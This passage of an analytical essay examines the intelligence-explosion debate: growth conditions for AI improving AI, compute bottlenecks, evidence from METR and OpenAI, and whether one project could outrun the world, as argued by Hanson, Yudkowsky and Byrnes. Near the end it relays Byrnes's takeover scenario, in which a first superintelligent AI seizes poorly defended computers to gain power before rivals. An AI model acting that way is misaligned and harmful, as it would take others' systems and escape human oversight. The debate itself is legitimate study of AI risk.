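| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| λ = 1, β = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
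| λ = 1, β = 1.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |

In the top row, any number of doublings fits into 41 months. No real system can keep doubling without limit in a finite time, so the model must stop applying at some point. In the bottom row, AI still improves itself, but ever more slowly, so recursive self-improvement alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the condition for an explosion as r > 1, where r is λ divided by β.

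If software has been improving at a steady rate, r is roughly that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measured effort by the number of human researchers and found that software had probably improved faster than that number grew, which would put r above 1. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1, and the estimates rely on poor measures of effort and progress.

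The value of r depends heavily on what counts as research effort, as an example with made-up numbers shows. If software triples each year while the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 1.6, or about 2.3. But researchers also need computers for experiments. If computing power has a weight of 40% in research effort and grows fourfold a year, r falls to 1.3. If hardware then stays fixed while AI labour grows, only the other 60% of effort rises with S. The relevant figure becomes 0.6 × 1.3, or about 0.8, which is below 1, so growth slows down.

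Even this assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats that as a separate condition. Ideas must not become harder to find too quickly, and labour must also substitute easily enough for computing power. If it substitutes poorly, adding labour without more computing power can raise research effort only up to a limit. In a standard formula with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one half, an infinite supply of AI researchers would only double research effort.

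The ideas that help only with more hardware, such as the transformer, also weaken the case. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is probably small because AI companies seem to measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for growing hardware to inflate the result. He wants the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

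### AI in AI research

AI now does a growing share of this research, so some evidence can come from AI development itself instead of fossils or reactors. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. But Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026, in the AI evaluation group METR's *Notes* series, that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

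METR reported on Anthropic's overall progress on 5 November 2026. According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, progress there had become about twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, and METR guessed that AI was the main cause. METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Davidson took the report as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. It counts against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power, but hardware might still cap the speedup at several times today's pace, and Davidson wrote that "It could still go either way."

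The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's speedup might be the same change a year later. This is a serious alternative, because a new training method can produce one lasting speedup without a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* also found that three of four measures of ability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared.

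*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

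*gw's Shortform* (2026) criticised METR's analysis for leaving out an ordinary explanation for the bend in the curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did the research, and the company then caught up by using computing power it already had. gw did not claim to know this was true, but considered it the hypothesis to beat. It fits the record well, since the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The same post doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code was small.

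Loss also misses much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve and explained that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Lorica also reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. To tell whether such a burst had started an explosion, researchers would need to know how much of the work the models did, and whether each improved model made the next improvement come sooner with hardware held fixed.

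## Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

If ten laboratories ran a self-improvement loop at once, the world would change faster, but none would necessarily pull ahead. Even a believer in the intelligence explosion has to explain why everyone else, using similar machines, would fail to keep up with the leader.

### Three growth transitions

Hanson said that the world's growth rate had risen a hundredfold or more, within a short time, when humans, farming and industry each arrived, and that the first movers gained less of an advantage each time. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because other species could hardly copy them or trade with them. He estimated that farming spread about half through farmers moving out and taking land, and half through locals copying them and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the industrial revolution,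 and northern Europe gained a lot more, but Hanson thought even northern Europe had not really taken over the world. At Jane Street, he and Yudkowsky debated a motion on whether AI would break this pattern.

Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, so the argument depends on Hanson's explanation that leads shrink when copying and trading become easier. Chimps gained nothing from living alongside people because they could not learn what people had learned. AI laboratories can hire one another's staff and read one another's papers, so they are much more like industrial regions than like chimps.

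People, however, may be left behind as chimps were. Yudkowsky pointed out in his closing statement that even if many projects shared the growth, it would leave behind people whose brains couldn't be upgraded. The history Hanson cites is better evidence about competition between AI projects than about how people would fare against machines.

### Which past events to compare with AI

Yudkowsky asked whether the next big change would look more like the rise of human intelligence or the industrial revolution. He expected one project to cross a threshold, as our ancestors did, while brains that could not be modified still did all the other thinking on the planet. In 2008 he had objected that farming "sets too low a standard" for comparison.

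Yudkowsky later complained about what he called "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a favourite set of past events and refuses to consider any other. He wrote in 2012 that Hanson treated farming and industry as the "one true analogy". Hanson replied in February 2013 in "Foom Debate, Again", reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook. He said he used the three transitions only as a weak starting estimate, and that they suggest such events are very rare and their gains have been spread more and more equally.

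Hanson argued more broadly that people should prefer concepts that researchers have already found useful on related problems. Economists have tested many models of growth against real cases, whereas Yudkowsky had made up his categories recently and nobody had tried them on real problems. Hanson granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and the growth rate had permanently jumped only three times.

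The last step is weaker than it looks, because Hanson himself expected machine intelligence to bring another great jump in growth. The rarity of such jumps therefore does not count against Yudkowsky in particular. They disagreed about how evenly the gains would be spread, and on that question Hanson was again relying on his three cases.

Hanson's advice about tested concepts has held up better. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, Hanson used ordinary economics to predict that AI systems would become more alike and that advances in one would help its competitors. Yudkowsky based his predictions about computing power, which were mostly wrong, on human evolution and skull sizes.

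The argument had changed little by 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson from that year, quotes his forecast that the economy would probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. In the exchange over that post, a defender of the forecast complained that the critic called estimates from historical trends arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating such rates. The critic relied instead on a mechanism, a feedback process that at some point starts to run away.

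### Separate species or one industry

Yudkowsky said in 2011 that AI projects behaved like species, which share genes only among their own members. Each project wrote its own code and made little use of what other projects' programs had learned. Hanson thought this was typical of researchers building demonstrations. The first car builders did not have to match their cars to roads and filling stations, but a car industry has to fit together with its suppliers and repair shops. He expected the same pressure to produce standards in AI.

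On this point the evidence clearly favours Hanson. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that two AIs would have trouble sharing knowledge even if they had the same design, because each would form its own concepts and they would in effect think in different languages. 1a3orn's review found that most of the field had since settled on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. Engineers routinely take what one network has learned about images or text and use it in another. They can also merge two differently adapted versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them. A better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text.

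But people do this exchanging, not the AIs themselves, and laboratories can build the same general kind of system, as Hanson expected, while keeping many of the details to themselves, as Yudkowsky expected. In a 2025 discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a post defending the basement scenario, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the improvements in language models since GPT-3 were substantially proprietary and that outsiders did not understand them well.

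### Leaks and secrets

Yudkowsky joked that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. A listener asked if the basement team would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world. "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement," he said. His serious argument was that a secretive team can use everyone else's published work and add its own discoveries, so it knows more than teams that publish everything. Yudkowsky asked whether any industry punishes firms that do this, and Hanson did not name one.

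Hanson said instead that secrets get out. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that departing employees will take some secrets with them, but accepts this because it learns its neighbours' secrets the same way. Sending staff to conferences has a similar effect. He added that a team that cuts itself off loses help, and compared it to a programming language, which improves faster when more people use it. Yudkowsky suspected that Jane Street used its own language, but somebody corrected him that it was "esoteric" rather than proprietary.

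When Hanson asked why firms did not keep more secrets, Yudkowsky replied that the NSA, the American electronic spying agency, did so successfully. That shows secrecy is possible for an organisation willing to make the sacrifices it requires. But the NSA does not need customers, whereas an AI company that wants to sell its system has to let people use it, and rivals can then see what is possible.

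Governments might have other reasons to close off a project. Hanson accepted that a country in a total war would be wise to keep a technology with strong military uses on its own side. Yudkowsky was not very afraid of government AI, because he thought progress depended on choosing good researchers and leaving them alone, and that governments were terrible at this. He dismissed throwing "warm computers" at the problem. Computing power now matters so much that his argument is a poor reason to rule out a government project.

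### Thirty small insights or one big one

The size of the missing insights affects how far ahead a team can get. Hanson said a team might have thirty insights its rivals lacked and still have only a small advantage, because the rivals would have thirty that the team lacked.

Suppose there are sixty insights, each improving a system by 5%, and chance decides which of two teams finds each one. All sixty together would make a system about 19 times as good (1.05^60). But the teams would typically end up about eight insights apart, so the leader's system would be about 1.5 times as good as the other team's (1.05^8). If a single insight provided the whole gain, the team that found it would be ahead by a factor of 19.

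A listener suggested that one key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of linked knowledge. Hanson asked, "But when?" One decisive idea gives a larger lead but may be harder to keep, since a departing employee can easily explain it to others, so its owner would have to finish using it before it leaked. Neither debater emphasised that a company with an enormous private collection of data might have a smaller lead but keep it for longer.

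### The relative speed of the leader

The same listener asked whether one project would be more likely to end up alone in front if a machine took less time to go from a tenth as effective as people at tasks like making better AI to ten times as effective. Both men agreed that it would.

Yudkowsky thought one project could outrun the rest of the world. Hanson first wanted to know whether one machine was improving or all the world's machines were. He said that a year would be a long time in an economy that doubled every month, and that small daily improvements would give nobody a lead if everybody shared them. But he agreed that a faster transition would make it more likely for one project to take the lead, if all other speeds stayed the same.

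Going from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability is a hundredfold gain. At Hanson's example rate of 1% a day, it would take 463 days. If two teams follow the same path at a steady rate and share nothing, a head start of L days in a passage of T days makes the leader 100^(L/T) times as able as the follower. This is what a 30-day head start would be worth:

| Length of the passage | Leader's advantage over the follower |
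|---|---|
| 463 days | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | 4.6 times |
| 30 days | 100 times |

A small gap between laboratories is therefore safe only while progress is slow. If the growth condition for an intelligence explosion holds, progress accelerates and the same head start gives the leader a larger advantage. Leaks reduce that advantage by shortening the head start. Even the bottom row compares the leader with only one rival, but foom requires the leader to beat all its rivals and the rest of the world combined.

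### The emulation threshold

Hanson thought Yudkowsky's worries did fit one case, brain emulation. An almost-right emulation does not work at all, so there is a sharp threshold. If computing is cheap when the first team crosses it, that team can run a huge number of fast emulations at once. With $100 million a year, a team could run a hundred emulations if each cost $1 million a year, or a million if each cost $100.

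The danger from brain emulation depends on which of the required technologies arrives last. If it is computing, which Hanson thought more likely, the first emulations will be expensive and their numbers will grow gradually. If it is scanning, he expected a big consortium to form and pay for the final scan. Learning to turn a scan into a model of working brain cells would be a more disruptive last step, because nobody could predict when it would happen. Hanson had thus accepted that a technology many people contributed to could still produce a sudden local lead.

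Near the end, another listener asked why a brain running twenty times faster would not lead to a local foom. Hanson answered that there would be no local foom if every team could run its emulations equally cheaply. Yudkowsky then brought up an analysis by Carl Shulman, who had contributed guest posts to the 2008 exchange. As Yudkowsky recalled it, a company whose emulations ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market because everyone would buy from it.

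He immediately mentioned evidence against this, a study he thought was by the consultancy McKinsey. It found that some factories were five times as productive as others, and that the less efficient ones still took ten years to go out of business. Hanson said he had blogged about it a few days earlier. He added that products can be better in many ways at once, and that even being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded the point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient".

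The comparison with factories may be misleading, because a better factory takes years to build, while a company can copy a better emulation as fast as it can find computers to run it on. The less efficient suppliers might then have much less than ten years. But they would still own their computers and could rent them to the winner or buy its emulations, so dominating the emulation market would not give the winner control of the world.

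### What it costs to stay in front

The cost of training has made it unlikely that a few friends in a basement could build AI of the present kind. Byrnes cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, probably mostly in 2022. One commenter on his post estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000, and would cost around $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, training GPT-4 would take roughly $13 million of computing, which many companies could afford.

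The leaders have to pay far more, because they keep increasing the amount of compute they use. The price of compute in that estimate falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year, while training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the cost of training a frontier model would more than triple every year, even as older models became cheap to match. This does not look much like Hanson's broad economy of small contributors either. Paul Christiano has said that the question is now mostly whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion, which he considers completely different from the basement scenario.

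Some of the gaps between the few companies that can afford to compete have been short. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached olympiad gold in the same month. If nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's recent speedup is right, Anthropic benefited from reasoning models about a year after OpenAI did. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power accounts for most performance at the frontier, which suggests that money and hardware have mattered more than any one company's secret.

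Products are an imperfect guide to who is ahead, because a company can use its best model internally before selling it, or never sell it. That matters a great deal if the model's main use is AI research. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Anybody with suitable hardware can then run and adapt the model, but having the weights does not give them the means to train its successor.

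### Byrnes's case for the basement

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks all this evidence is about the wrong kind of machine. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that researchers will eventually discover a kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. His main evidence is the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts random. One brain design, specified by a fairly small genome, was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2011 argument, but Byrnes adds some numbers.

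Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an AI to human level, although he expects researchers to use something like ten of the more powerful data-centre chips. He expects the training to need a thousandth of the computing that companies were using to train language models in 2022. With GPT-4 as the benchmark, that would cost about $13,000 at the price given above. Once the new approach was doing anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of further work, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research over the same stretch. He expects the AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less, and does not rule out that this could happen within a single training run.

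His version of foom does not require recursive self-improvement. He thinks that an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be good at almost everything else, so the critical jump would be over before it began to redesign itself. Yudkowsky usually presented recursive self-improvement and local takeoff together, but if he is right, evidence against a software explosion would not rule out a local takeoff.

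Low cost could let a small team build a superintelligence first, but it would also give that team far more potential rivals than OpenAI has today. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups would be able to train one once they knew how. To keep its lead, the team would need to keep the method secret or move very fast. Byrnes relies mostly on speed. He thinks the first such AI could take over poorly defended computers and use them to gain still more before anybody else had a comparable system.

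Greenblatt replied that weaker versions of the new approach would come first, and that developers would combine them with language models and run them on very large clusters. He expected somebody with much more hardware to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also doubted that a simple idea must be quick to perfect, writing that a thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of work to reach their current level. He estimated from the record of Go programs that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

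That last figure would slow down a company already spending billions, but it would hardly matter to Byrnes's researchers, since 300 runs at $13,000 each come to about $4 million. A lot depends, then, on how inefficient the first working version is. If it needs a giant cluster, the existing companies will probably get there first and have time to react to one another. If it is cheap from the start, Greenblatt's period of warning could be very short.

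Another commenter argued that evolution must have built the brain from many parts that were each useful on their own, because it cannot plan ahead. Researchers might then find some of the parts and get a mediocre AI long before they found the rest. Someone replied that the steam engine also developed step by step, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. Byrnes answered that a half-finished brain would do nothing language models could not already do, so nobody would find it impressive. One critic in the LessWrong comments on *Foom and Doom 1* accepted that AI was nowhere near the limits of efficiency, but said only Byrnes's intuition supported the claim that a small, little-watched group would get there suddenly.

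I think that criticism is fair.

The cortex shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that the last stretch of work towards building one is short. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a code library or a search engine. METR guessed that AI was the main reason the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which counts against this expectation. In a July 2026 addition, Byrnes still held that improvements in language models accumulate slowly largely because the models depend on data and computing power, and that this slow accumulation would not carry over to brain-like AI.

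### How the two men's views have moved

Hanson has changed his mind very little about locality. In 2014, after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he asked again how one small project could innovate faster than a whole world already trying its best. He argued that feedback between better software and better research would not be enough, because it would work nearly as well outside the project as inside. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square. He still made an exception for emulations.

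In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that citations of academic papers gave no sign of progress arriving in big lumps. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he stressed that the leading venture would have to stop others from using its key innovation throughout its explosive growth and manage the enormous coordination problems inside its own system.

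That year he put the chance of such a scenario at "much less than one percent", according to a linkpost of his *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*. He argued that sudden large advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project are each rare, so a technology with all three features must be rarer still. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be one in a thousand. But they may not be independent, since an AI that improved very suddenly would need to keep its secret for only a short time. His estimate is hard to compare with the "below 1%" he gave in 2008, because the later scenario includes an AI whose goals change radically as it grows.

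Yudkowsky's position has changed more. In 2006 the Singularity Institute was asking for money to build a self-improving AI itself, and in 2011 he told the Jane Street audience that he would prefer more secrecy in the field. He said secrecy would help "localized concentrations of intelligence", which made him feel slightly better about the outcome. He has since called for international law to ban huge clusters of AI chips. 1a3orn inferred that Yudkowsky had at least partly changed his mind about hardware, because such a ban would push researchers towards better algorithms, which Yudkowsky used to consider the main danger.

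In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called self-explanatory. The title's claim applies equally to a giant company, a team in a basement, and even a careful project with a long lead, the kind Yudkowsky had once hoped to run.
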